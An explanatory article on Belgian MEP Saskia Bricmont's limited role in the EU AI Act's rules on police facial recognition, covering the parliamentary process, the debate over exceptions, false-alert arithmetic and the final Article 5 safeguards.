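# Saskia Bricmont and the limits on surveillance in the EU AI Act

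## Saskia Bricmont's role in the European Parliament

Saskia Bricmont is a Belgian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2019. She belongs to Ecolo, the Green party of French-speaking Belgium, and to the Parliament's Greens/EFA group, which includes Greens, regionalists and a few Pirate Party members. She has done much of her work on surveillance through the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), which deals with laws on policing, borders, asylum and data protection.

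During Bricmont's first term, the EU wrote the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans some uses of artificial intelligence and sets duties for others according to risk. One of its most disputed parts concerned remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Greens wanted to ban this in public places. Bricmont voted in committee for the Parliament's version of the law, but other Greens negotiated it. Judging how large a part she played requires knowing how the Parliament divides its work.

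### Career and posts

Bricmont began her political career as a councillor in the Walloon town of Ath, serving from 2012 to 2015, according to EU Agenda's *Saskia Bricmont*. She was elected to the European Parliament in May 2019 and again in June 2024. She has been on LIBE throughout, and joined the Committee on International Trade in 2020. A short biography from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, also mentions the committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware, which secretly takes over a phone and reads its contents. She sat on that committee from March 2022 to July 2023, while the committees were working through the AI Act.

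In October 2022 she was also the group's vice-coordinator in LIBE, according to the Greens/EFA profile page *Saskia Bricmont* (2022). Each political group has one coordinator per committee, and the vice-coordinator is that person's deputy. The coordinators meet to decide which group gets which report, and each has a large say in which member of their own group takes which file. The post of vice-coordinator gives its holder some influence over the group's work across the committee, but no part in negotiating any particular law.

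Greens/EFA's *Saskia Bricmont* (2026) shows that Bricmont had moved up to coordinator by March 2026. She was by then a substitute on the trade committee, where she had earlier been a full member, and on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO). MP of the Week's *Saskia BRICMONT* (2026), an unofficial tracker of members' meetings, still listed her on all three committees on 8 June 2026. IMCO shared the AI Act with LIBE, but Bricmont was not on IMCO in October 2022, when negotiations on the Act were well under way.

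### How the AI Act went through the Parliament

Nearly every EU law begins as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can both amend the proposal, and it becomes law only when both adopt the same text. Most of the Parliament's work on a proposal happens in a committee, which appoints a rapporteur to draft the Parliament's changes and later lead its side in talks with the Council. Each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to negotiate with the rapporteur on its behalf.

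The AI Act proposal reached the Parliament on 22 April 2021. The rapporteurs were not in place until 1 December (European Parliament, 2023). IMCO and LIBE handled the law jointly, so there were two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for LIBE. Under this joint procedure, the members of both committees debate and vote as one body. Five other committees, including those for transport, culture and legal affairs, wrote opinions.

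Benifei and Tudorache presented a draft report dated 20 April 2022, and other members had until 1 June to propose amendments. Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) put the number of amendments in the lead committees at more than 3,300. No committee can sensibly vote on that many one at a time, so the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs sort them by subject and merge them into compromise amendments, mostly in closed meetings. A member who wants to change a law at this stage needs to attend those meetings or persuade someone who does.

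The two committees discussed the amendments on 30 June 2022 and the emerging compromises on 26 October. On 11 May 2023 they adopted the resulting text by 83 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the full Parliament debated it on 13 June and voted the next day.

That June vote set the position that the Parliament's negotiators took into the trilogue, the closed talks among the Parliament, the Council and the Commission on a final text. The negotiators first met on the evening of the vote, then again on 18 July, 2–3 October and 24 October. The last session opened on 6 December and ended with a deal on 8 December. That session lasted 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024).

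The LIBE and IMCO committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The full Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. Members voted on two rather different texts, the Parliament's own in May and June 2023 and the compromise with the governments in early 2024, so one cannot infer a member's view of the second from their support for the first.

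### Who did the work for the Greens

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member and shadow rapporteur in IMCO, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member and shadow rapporteur in LIBE, negotiated the AI Act for Greens/EFA. When the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, the group's press release, *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), quoted only these two members and did not mention Bricmont. In it, Lagodinsky called the bans on biometric mass surveillance and on AI for predictive policing "a big win for our group". Biometric mass surveillance is the campaigners' term for biometric monitoring of people in public spaces without individual suspicion, and predictive policing means using data to estimate who will commit a crime, or where.

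Patrick Breyer, a German member of the Pirate Party, led the group's campaign against biometric surveillance. He had been its shadow rapporteur on an earlier LIBE report about AI in criminal law. According to Greens/EFA's *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance*, the report backed a ban on police biometric processing that would lead to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces. The Parliament adopted the report on 6 October 2021 as a resolution without legal force, but the vote recorded majority support for such a ban before the committees had appointed rapporteurs for the AI Act.

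Other Greens had smaller roles on the file. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate, wrote the culture committee's opinion. Alviina Alametsä of Finland was shadow rapporteur for the transport committee's opinion. Anna Cavazzini of Germany chaired IMCO during part of the process. With so many colleagues in formal roles, a reader could easily credit the work to "the Greens on LIBE" and then to Bricmont.

The minutes of the committee meetings are consistent with this. According to the Danish-language minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2022), Lagodinsky spoke for the Greens in both committees on 30 June 2022. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) record that van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky both spoke on 26 October. Bricmont is on neither attendance list, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because most members left the AI Act to the people negotiating it. LIBE had several dozen full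 members, and apart from those in the chair, only three of them appear on the June list and two on the October one.

The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists Bricmont among the 83 members who voted in favour of the text on 11 May 2023, with ten other Greens, including Breyer and van Sparrentak. She was a full member with no known part in drafting it. Lagodinsky, the negotiator for LIBE, has no recorded vote on the text that day. Both sets of minutes list him as a substitute in LIBE, and a substitute may vote only in place of an absent full member.

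Her vote shows that she accepted the package, but it is weak evidence of her view of any single article. The same majority included 26 members of the centre-right European People's Party and four from the far-right Identity and Democracy group, a coalition too broad to share one opinion on facial recognition. Of the six members of The Left who took part, four voted against and two abstained. Evidence of Bricmont's own view on facial recognition has to come from what she said or signed.

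### The missing amendments

In December 2024, Parltrack, an independent database that uses software to collect the Parliament's records, listed 1,937 amendments by Bricmont, none of which concerned the AI Act. Of these, 180 concerned the mandate of Europol, the EU's police agency, which collects and analyses data for national forces.

The totals may overstate how many amendments she drafted herself, since members often table amendments together and a colleague may have written many of those listed. Even so, the contrast between the two files is large. About one in eleven of her listed amendments concerned the Europol law.

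Bricmont appears to have tabled no amendments to the AI Act, but this finding comes from Parltrack, not from a check of the official documents. Parltrack's *Activities of Alviina ALAMETSÄ related to 2021/0106(COD)* credits Alametsä with 348 amendments to the law, so the database did not leave out the file or the Greens entirely. It may still have missed some signatures, because the official amendments in the two lead committees fill nine separate documents, and software that extracts names from them can miss some. A single Bricmont signature in any of those documents would change the finding.

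Even if it were confirmed that Bricmont tabled no amendments to the AI Act, that would not show indifference. When a political group has shadow rapporteurs on a file, its other members commonly send them requests instead of tabling competing amendments. These requests leave no public record, so nobody can tell whether Bricmont made any, or how many.

### What a member without the file could still do

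As a full member of LIBE, Bricmont could also table her own amendments to the AI Act in committee or co-sign a colleague's. In plenary, an amendment needs the backing of the responsible committee, a political group or one-twentieth of all members (36 people in 2023), so an individual member usually takes part by signing one that others have organised.

She could also put written questions to the Commission, up to twenty in any three months. A question does not change a draft law, but the Commission must answer it on the record, for instance by explaining how it reads a clause or whether a police force's use of a system is lawful. Members can also sign open letters, which require no formal procedure. They do so across group lines, often together with civil society organisations. A letter can be the most precise statement available of the position of a member outside the negotiating team, since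 it addresses one issue and the member has freely chosen to sign it. Signing commits a member to what the letter asks for, which may be less than what its organisers campaign for.

The Parliament divides speaking time in a plenary debate among the groups, which tend to give it to their negotiators first. Other members can ask for one of the short slots at the end or submit a written explanation of their vote. When a file is put to a vote, in committee and in plenary, a member not assigned to it has the same single vote as a shadow rapporteur.

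The European Parliament's *Declarations Saskia BRICMONT* lists 22 conflict-of-interest declarations that Bricmont signed as a shadow rapporteur between July 2024 and February 2026, 13 of them for LIBE. At least one file appears more than once. The files include the EU's funding for internal security from 2028 to 2034, for which Bricmont (2026) declared herself shadow rapporteur in LIBE in *Déclarations de connaissance de conflits d'intérêts*. She had the same role on an agreement between Europol and Ecuador, according to the European Parliament's *Saskia BRICMONT*. That page also records a speech she gave in March 2026 on spyware in Greece.

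In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, and IMCO and LIBE again took the proposal jointly. The European Parliament's rapporteurs are Michael McNamara and Arba Kokalari. Kokalari was one of the seven members who voted against the May 2023 text. Bricmont now sits on both committees, but her declarations up to March 2026 include none for this file, so another Green seems to have negotiated this one too.

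## The case for banning facial recognition in public and the case for exceptions

On 13 April 2021, about a week before the Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, news outlets reported on a leaked draft. Two days later, 40 members of the Parliament, including Bricmont, wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, and five of her colleagues. Their letter, *To the European Commission* (2021), by Breyer, Alametsä, Andresen and colleagues, makes the fullest argument for a ban of any text that carries Bricmont's name.

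The leaked draft prohibited indiscriminate surveillance, but only of "all natural persons". The signatories pointed out that no system watches everyone on earth, so the prohibition as worded would not apply to any system. The draft also exempted public authorities, and private firms working for them, when they acted to safeguard public security. The signatories wanted that exemption deleted because public security is the usual justification for mass surveillance. They also feared that the articles on biometric surveillance might give police a legal basis for practices that data protection law already forbade. They asked for "a clear ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces", arguing that the technology wrongly reports large numbers of innocent people, discriminates against under-represented groups and deters people who feel watched from doing lawful things.

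Breyer probably wrote the text. His name comes first, with the others in alphabetical order, and that October he repeated the sentence about innocent people, discrimination and the chilling effect almost word for word in a Greens/EFA press release. Bricmont agreed to the text, as did several liberals and Social Democrats and Tom Vandendriessche of the far-right Flemish party Vlaams Belang.

Bricmont signed a letter attacking a blanket exemption for public security, but this doesn't fully show what she thought of the exceptions that members later disputed. The Commission's published proposal was narrower, allowing live identification only to search for a missing person, locate a suspect in a serious crime or prevent a terrorist threat. The argument against the blanket exemption applies fairly directly to the last two uses, but much less clearly to the search for a missing person.

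In her reply of 10 May, von der Leyen (2021) agreed that mass surveillance technologies risk "having a chilling effect on our democratic principles". But she called only the "unconditional" use of remote biometric identification particularly intrusive, which left room for its use under conditions.

In October 2021, Bricmont and Breyer hosted the online launch of a study on biometric mass surveillance in the EU that the Greens/EFA group had commissioned. The programme included a Belgian case, an experiment at Zaventem airport outside Brussels, and tests at Berlin's Südkreuz station. In its biography of Bricmont on the event page, *LIVE WEBINAR* (2021), the group describes her as involved in the campaign against mass surveillance and for a ban on facial recognition. No speech, interview or written question has surfaced in which she argues for a ban in her own words.

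### The resolution of October 2021

Earlier that month the Parliament had adopted LIBE's report on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to Engadget's *European Parliament calls for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces*. Members also wanted to ban private facial recognition databases, such as the American company Clearview AI's, and said the authorities should monitor only people suspected of a crime.

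Centre-right members tried and failed to defeat the call for a ban, as EUobserver's *MEPs back EU facial-recognition ban for police* reported. The Commission then had three months to either promise legislation or explain why it would not, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament votes in favor of banning the use of facial recognition* (2021).

The resolution's wording left room for the later dispute over exceptions. The *Open letter to MEPs* (2022) from ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, quotes the resolution's ban as covering processing "that leads to mass surveillance". Opponents of exceptions argue that any live search leads to mass surveillance, because the camera has to scan everyone to find one person. Supporters of exceptions could accept the wording and answer that a search for one named suspect, on a judge's order, is not mass surveillance. How Bricmont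 voted on the resolution is unconfirmed.

### What the Greens argued in June 2023

Supporters of a ban and supporters of exceptions argued their cases in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023. The full record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), contains no speech or written statement by Bricmont. Five other members of her group spoke, and four of them discussed surveillance.

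Van Sparrentak, speaking for the group, asked whether people wanted to live under cameras that let governments and companies know every day where they were and what they were doing. Kolaja made a similar point about where people walk and whom they talk to. This is an argument about anonymity, and on this view a camera that recognised everyone perfectly would be worse than one that made mistakes. Campaigners outside the Parliament put it more strongly. AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*, published with more than 50 other organisations, said that remote identification destroys the possibility of anonymity in public.

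Breyer told members that people under constant surveillance are no longer free, and that automated monitoring of behaviour destroys protest and diversity. He also said that biometric mass surveillance had never found a terrorist or prevented an attack, and had led to countless arrests of innocent people. He gave no source for either claim, and a single counterexample would refute the first.

Several Greens worried about who might control the cameras later. Kolaja asked members to imagine the worst politician in their own country with a remote control for such a system. Lagodinsky cited Russia, where he said police had used facial recognition under criminal law to pull people out of metro stations and off the streets for political reasons.

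### The case for exceptions

Members of the European People's Party (EPP) mostly accepted a general ban on live facial recognition, but they wanted the Commission's exceptions restored.

Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member, began by talking about child abductions. He said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within the first three hours, and that "When a child goes missing, every second counts." If police already have a photograph of the child and cameras at the stations, the child may die because a rule makes them wait and search recordings afterwards. Lenaers accepted that the law must protect citizens from AI, but thought it should also let the police use AI to protect them. His figure covers only abductions that end in death, a small part of all missing-child cases, and it doesn't measure how often a camera would find the child in time. But because most of these deaths happen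 within hours, searching recorded images the next day is a poor substitute for a live search.

Andreas Schwab of Germany added that EU law ought to respect the experience of countries with a history of terrorism. He insisted that total surveillance would stay illegal. Tom Vandenkendelaere, a Flemish Christian Democrat, set out the conditions in a written statement: a judge's prior permission and limits on time and place. One of his examples was a terrorist on the run after an attack.

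Javier Zarzalejos of Spain argued that the constant comparison with China was a way of silencing the debate. He said nobody was proposing the Chinese system, and the question was whether states under the rule of law could make specific exceptions for legitimate security concerns. His complaint is fair, because several opponents spoke as if a court order for a few hours at one railway station were little different from permanent tracking of a population.

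Support for exceptions went beyond the EPP. Andrus Ansip, an Estonian liberal, argued in writing that laws should restrict how people use a technology rather than ban it. He would have let courts permit live recognition to prevent or solve especially serious crimes.

The text that the committees had sent to plenary prohibited live identification outright, but it had its own exception, which let police identify people from recorded images when prosecuting serious crimes, with a judge's authorisation (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*). Benifei relied on this in his reply to the EPP: "when the worst happens, we can act." So the Greens who backed the package had accepted a narrow police exception for recordings, and the dispute in plenary was over live use. Benifei's answer works for a murder that has already happened, but it does little for the missing child, where the aim is to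 intervene before the crime is complete.

### Whether a narrow exception stays narrow

Rob Rooken, a Dutch conservative who opposed both live and retrospective identification, warned that exceptions begin with terrorists and missing children, then extend to serious crime and later to other suspects, until everyone is under surveillance.

The debate gives this some support. Schwab told Lagodinsky that his group, the EPP, wanted only two exceptions, for missing children and terrorism. Lenaers added serious criminals. Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, set the threshold at offences punishable by at least three years in prison, which covers far more than terrorism. Sara Skyttedal, a Swedish EPP member, complained that the left would also stop the use of AI for border surveillance. Four members of the same group described four different scopes in one afternoon, before any exception had become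 law.

This matters more if police would often have reason to switch the cameras on. Breyer argued that the exceptions were an illusion because judges have orders out for thousands of people at any time. If each order could justify a live search, police would always have someone to look for, and a system meant for emergencies could run every day. The argument is strong against Didier's threshold but much weaker against Schwab's two grounds, particularly if a judge must approve each search and limit it to a set place and a few hours.

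When the Greens' study came out in October 2021, police in eleven EU countries were already using facial recognition on recorded images in criminal investigations, and eight more countries were expected to follow, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI. Belgium was in neither group. These figures show that police forces adopt the technology readily, but they are not evidence that a narrow exception grew wider. Showing that would require following one law over several years.

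In their 2021 letter, Bricmont and the other signatories noted that judges had repeatedly struck down laws on the bulk processing of personal data, including the EU's Data Retention Directive. They gave this as a reason to delete the public security exemption, but it also supports the position of Zarzalejos, who trusted European courts to keep exceptions within bounds. However, court action can take years. The Court of Justice annulled the directive in 2014, eight years after the EU adopted it.

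Lagodinsky's Russian example raises a harder problem, since a government that no longer obeys its courts would ignore both a ban and a judge's limits on a camera network. Under a ban, however, it would first have to buy the software and connect the cameras, whereas under an exception the police would already have a working system and trained staff. This advantage of a ban is smaller the more equipment the police would own anyway for searching recordings.

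### What "up to 99%" measures

In their press release on the 2021 resolution, the Greens wrote of "error rates of up to 99%". Breyer used the same number for false suspicions in the 2023 debate. Neither gave a source. Breyer's wording suggests that up to 99% of the system's alerts concern the wrong person, though many readers would take the Greens' phrase to mean that the software misidentifies 99 faces in every 100.

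A facial recognition system can be accurate about most faces and still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 100,000 people walk through a station and police are looking for 10 of them. A system that recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would find 9 of the 10 and flag about 100 other people. Police would receive about 109 alerts, and about 92% of them would be false.

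In general, if N people pass, W of them are wanted, h is the share of wanted people whom the system finds and f is the share of other people whom it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are false = f(N − W) / [f(N − W) + hW]

The result depends heavily on W, which is unrelated to the software's quality. In every case in the table, 100,000 people pass and the system finds 90% of those wanted. The numbers of correct alerts are averages, so 0.9 means a 90% chance of finding one person.

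| Wanted people | Others wrongly flagged | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.9 | 100 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 9 | 1 | 10% |

A figure of 99% is therefore quite possible, and the same equipment produces 92% if ten wanted people walk by and 99% if only one does. The figure is misleading as a general "error rate" because it describes one combination of crowd, watchlist and software. Judging a real deployment requires knowing how many faces were scanned, how many alerts were raised and how many of those alerts were correct.

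Longer watchlists also produce more false matches, because the software compares each face with every person on the list. The chance of a false match rises roughly in proportion to the number of entries while that chance is small. If a list of 1,000 people wrongly flags 0.1% of passers-by, a list with one missing child on it would wrongly flag about one in a million. Scanning 100,000 people would then probably produce no false alerts, and scanning ten million across a city would produce about ten. Police could check ten photographs in minutes. The accuracy objection is therefore strong against long lists of suspects but much weaker against the EPP's best example, the search for a missing child. Widening the exception to cover more people would also make the scanning less accurate.

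The harm from a false alert depends on what police do next. An officer may glance at two pictures and dismiss the match, or may stop and search somebody. Errors may also be more common for some groups. In the 2021 resolution, members cited evidence that such systems misidentify people from ethnic minorities. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the 100,000 passers-by and the system wrongly flags 0.5% of its members. That group would account for 50 false alerts, half the total in the example, while the overall rate could still be 0.1%.

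Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, raised the opposite error, in which the system misses a wanted person. He described a Pentagon test in which soldiers got past an AI detector by somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes, and concluded that people who want to hide will always manage to. The test is weak evidence about facial recognition because it involved detecting people, not recognising faces. Still, a fugitive can cover his face and a kidnapped child generally can't, which is another reason to treat the two exceptions separately.

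### The vote of 14 June 2023

The EPP lost on this question in committee in May but tabled amendments again for the plenary to restore the Commission's three grounds for live identification. Lagodinsky asked Schwab whether it was acceptable to stab the rapporteurs in the back. Schwab replied that his group had asked for a separate vote in committee too, so it had deceived nobody.

The Parliament rejected all of the EPP's amendments on biometric identification and then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. Benifei said afterwards that a very large majority of the EPP had supported the text. The final total therefore overstates support for the ban, because many of the 499 had just tried to loosen it.

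Bricmont's votes that day, on the whole text and on the amendments, are unconfirmed. She probably voted for the whole text, given her vote in committee a month earlier, but her votes on the amendments would be better evidence of her view of exceptions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023) lists ten separate votes on Article 5, which covers prohibited uses, though not all concerned biometrics.

The Greens' side lost the vote on banning automated behavioural surveillance, in which software looks for unusual conduct without necessarily identifying anyone. The ban failed by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, according to Patrick Breyer's *Historic vote* (2023). In March, about 40 members from five groups, including Greens/EFA, had written to the French Parliament urging it to drop a plan for AI surveillance in the year of the Paris Olympics, Agence Europe reported. It is also unconfirmed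 whether Bricmont signed the letter.

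## The exceptions in the final AI Act and the objections to them

The Parliament entered the trilogue in June 2023 seeking a complete ban on live facial recognition in public, but the deal reached in December included three exceptions for the police. Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* called the deal a departure from the June position. The exceptions resemble the three grounds in the Commission's 2021 proposal, but the final text attaches more conditions to them.

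### Live identification under Article 5

Article 5 prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless they strictly need it for one of three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or a threat to someone's life or safety; or to locate or identify a person suspected of a serious crime. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the rule by holding the images back for a minute.

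Some of these grounds are looser than others. In *Article 5*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, a threat to life must be "specific, substantial and imminent", while a terrorist threat need only be "genuine and foreseeable", so an attack that might be months away could qualify. For suspects, the offence must appear in the Act's Annex II and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned. The annex's 16 entries include terrorism, murder, rape and kidnapping, but also drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage.

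The Commission had proposed 32 categories of offence, taken from the European arrest warrant, and a threshold of three years. The negotiators halved the list and raised the threshold, but widened "missing children" to missing people of any age. The final exceptions are narrower than Didier wanted in the June debate but much wider than Schwab's two grounds of missing children and terrorism.

These rules concern law enforcement. If a shop or a football club scans its visitors' faces, the EU's general data protection law applies instead. Article 5 also bans anyone, including companies and police, from building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or CCTV footage (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a journal's reprint of the Act).

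### A missing child at a railway station

Suppose a nine-year-old girl disappears at a station. Her parents give the police a recent photograph, and the station's cameras can feed facial recognition software. Searching for a missing person is a permitted purpose under the AI Act, even if the police do not suspect a crime.

Police need a national law to identify people live by scanning their faces, because the AI Act does not itself authorise it. Without such a law, they cannot run a live search, however urgent the case. Each member state decides whether to allow live identification and for which of the three purposes, and must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. A state may allow it for missing people but not for suspects, or not at all.

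Before a live search, the police force must also assess how the system affects fundamental rights and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. The assessment must cover whom the system could harm and how staff will oversee it. In an emergency the police may register the system afterwards, but they must still complete the assessment first.

A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions bind the police, must then approve each use in advance, after seeing objective evidence or clear indications that it is necessary and proportionate. The approval must limit the period, the area and the people searched for. Here the limits might be one photograph, the cameras at this station and the next few stops, and the rest of the day.

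If the police cannot wait for authorisation, they may start at once but must apply for it without undue delay, within 24 hours at most. They must then explain why they did not apply earlier, according to recital 35 in the Act's explanatory preamble, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. If the judge refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. They may still keep material they lawfully obtained under other rules, according to the same recital in the copy from DATUREX, a German data protection firm, so the station's ordinary recordings might not have to be deleted.

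Police must request authorisation within 24 hours, but Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge's answer. At a station with 100,000 passengers a day, police could scan all of them before anyone outside the force had considered whether they should. Without this procedure, though, the exception would be of little use to the girl, because Lenaers's argument in June was about the first three hours.

An officer has to check any match the software finds, because the police may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based on the software's output alone. If the picture shows the girl with an unknown man and the police want to search for his face too, they need the legal ground for searching for suspects, which covers kidnapping, and an authorisation that includes him.

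After a search, the police notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises the AI Act in each country. These authorities report the number and results of authorisation decisions to the Commission each year. Article 5 does not require the police to publish how many faces they scanned or how many alerts were false, so the official reports may not show how accurate the searches were.

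### Searching recordings

The Act treats retrospective identification as a high-risk use and allows it under conditions. The main condition, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 26.10*, is that police searching for a person suspected or convicted of an offence must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The Act sets no list of offences or minimum sentence for these searches, so even the theft of a bicycle could qualify if the search is strictly necessary for that investigation.

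Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera films a robbery, for example, they can compare the robber's face with a database to find a name. This is probably among the most common uses of the technology. Police do need authorisation to search footage for the past movements of a suspect they have already identified. There is some sense in this distinction, since weeks of a person's movements reveal more than a name does, but a wrong match at the first stage can still put an innocent person under investigation.

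| | Live identification | Identification from recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Prohibited, with exceptions | Permitted, with conditions |
| Offences | 16 categories, maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who authorises | A judge or an independent authority | A judge or an administrative authority subject to court review |
| Latest time to apply | 24 hours after starting, in urgent cases only | 48 hours |
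| Authorisation to name an unknown suspect | Required | Not required |

The Act does not require authorisation to search recordings for the missing girl, because that requirement applies to searches for suspects and convicts. A country that keeps the full ban on live searches can still search recordings for her, though it loses time.

Parliament's negotiators conceded even more on identifying people in recordings than on live identification. Parliament's text of June 2023 banned the practice with a narrow exception for serious crimes, but the final Act generally permits it.

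### The exemption for national security

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act, regardless of who uses them. If an intelligence service scans a station for a foreign agent, Article 5 does not require it to obtain authorisation or notify anyone. A police unit or private contractor doing the same work may also be exempt.

Governments had a legal argument for the national security exemption, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still bind the security services. The exemption covers systems used "exclusively" for national security, so if the police also use such a system for ordinary crime, the Act applies to that use.

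The line between policing and national security is hardest to draw in terrorism cases. Police trying to prevent an attack need a judge's approval under Article 5, while a security service pursuing the same suspect might not, and governments have considerable freedom to decide which of them takes the case. In 2021, Bricmont signed a letter criticising an exemption for "public security". The final exemption covers fewer purposes, because ordinary policing stays under the Act, but it removes all of the Act's safeguards where it applies.

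### The vote of 13 March 2024

Bricmont voted for the final Act. The roll call of the European Parliament lists her among the 523 members in favour.

Greens/EFA voted 58 to 6 in favour, according to totals drawn from European Parliament records. The six opponents were the group's four Pirates (Breyer, Kolaja, Markéta Gregorová and Mikuláš Peksa) and two French members, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême. All three Belgian Greens voted in favour, and Marc Botenga of The Left was the only Belgian member to vote against. Bricmont sided with the group's negotiators, van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky, rather than with Breyer.

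There is no known comment by Bricmont on the December deal or the March vote. In a press release about the whole law, her group welcomed "a historic step" towards ethical AI governance and quoted Lagodinsky (Greens/EFA, 2024).

Members could only accept or reject the whole package, which also regulates AI in hiring, schools and many other fields. The EPP backed it by 153 votes to 1, with Lenaers, Schwab and Zarzalejos all in favour, so members who had demanded the exceptions voted the same way as members who had fought them. Bricmont may have thought the exceptions acceptable, or she may have disliked them but preferred this law to none. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had criticised the rules on retrospective identification, abstained.

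### Objections to the deal and its defence

After the December deal, Amnesty International argued that no safeguard could prevent the harm facial recognition does to human rights. On the day of the vote, ARTICLE 19's *EU* (2024) welcomed many of the Act's prohibitions but regretted that it did not completely ban some of the most harmful biometric uses. A better procedure would not have satisfied these critics, because the cameras would still scan every passer-by.

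Others objected more to how the negotiators had drafted the rules. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi wrote for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (2024), that the Act took basic steps to protect rights but had "glaring loopholes", which member states would have to close. In April a coalition that included European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, issued a joint statement, AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024).

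Karen Melchior, a Danish liberal who negotiated the Act for her group in the legal affairs committee, defended the outcome. In *AI Act*, she described the Commission's original ban as full of loopholes and credited the Parliament with opposing them. The shorter list of offences and the duty to assess and register systems partly support her view, but the three grounds for live use remained.

Defenders can also argue that the Act is stricter than earlier law. A 2016 directive already allowed police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary and with safeguards, but it had no list of crimes and did not require a judge to approve each live search. The AI Act adds both and lets states adopt stricter rules. One worry in the 2021 letter was that the new law might give police a legal basis they had previously lacked, but a recital rules out using the Act as a legal basis for processing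 personal data under the 2016 directive. The political worry remains, because a government that wants live facial recognition now has an outline for a national law and can tell its parliament that the EU approves.

National parliaments are free to set stricter rules, but if they do nothing, live identification by the police stays prohibited, while identification from recordings remains available wherever existing law permits it. Campaigners therefore have to block a new law to keep the ban on live identification, but to restrict identification from recordings they have to get a new law passed, which is usually harder.

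The limits also do not apply fully across the EU. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the police bans rest on the treaty article on data protection. The Act's other bans rest on the article on the internal market. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from parts of EU police and justice law, so the recitals exempt Denmark, and partly exempt Ireland, from the rules on live identification.

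### The bans since February 2025

The bans in Article 5 took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission approved its interpretation of them, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the bans definitively.

Since August 2025, a company that breaks Article 5 has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities, so in some countries a police force might face no fine. No police force is publicly known to have been penalised for using live facial recognition.

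It is unclear whether Belgium has adopted a law to use the exceptions. Without such a law, the Act forbids Belgian police to use live biometric identification in public places, even in the case of the missing girl. No statement by Bricmont on Belgium's choice or on the guidelines has been found.

### The amendments of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to postpone and simplify duties, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Van Sparrentak accused the Commission of giving in to the Trump administration and technology lobbies, according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain*. In an open letter, 127 civil society organisations and unions had already urged the Commission to stop.

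The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It accepted later deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometric ones, as Biometric Update reported in *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications*. Bricmont was one of 7 members of her group who voted against, while 38 voted in favour and 3 abstained, according to the European Parliament's roll call. Van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and the Flemish Green Sara Matthieu supported the text.

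This is the first known vote on the AI Act in which Bricmont opposed the group's original negotiators. Her reasons are not on record. She may have objected to the delay, to some other part of the package, or to reopening the Act at all.

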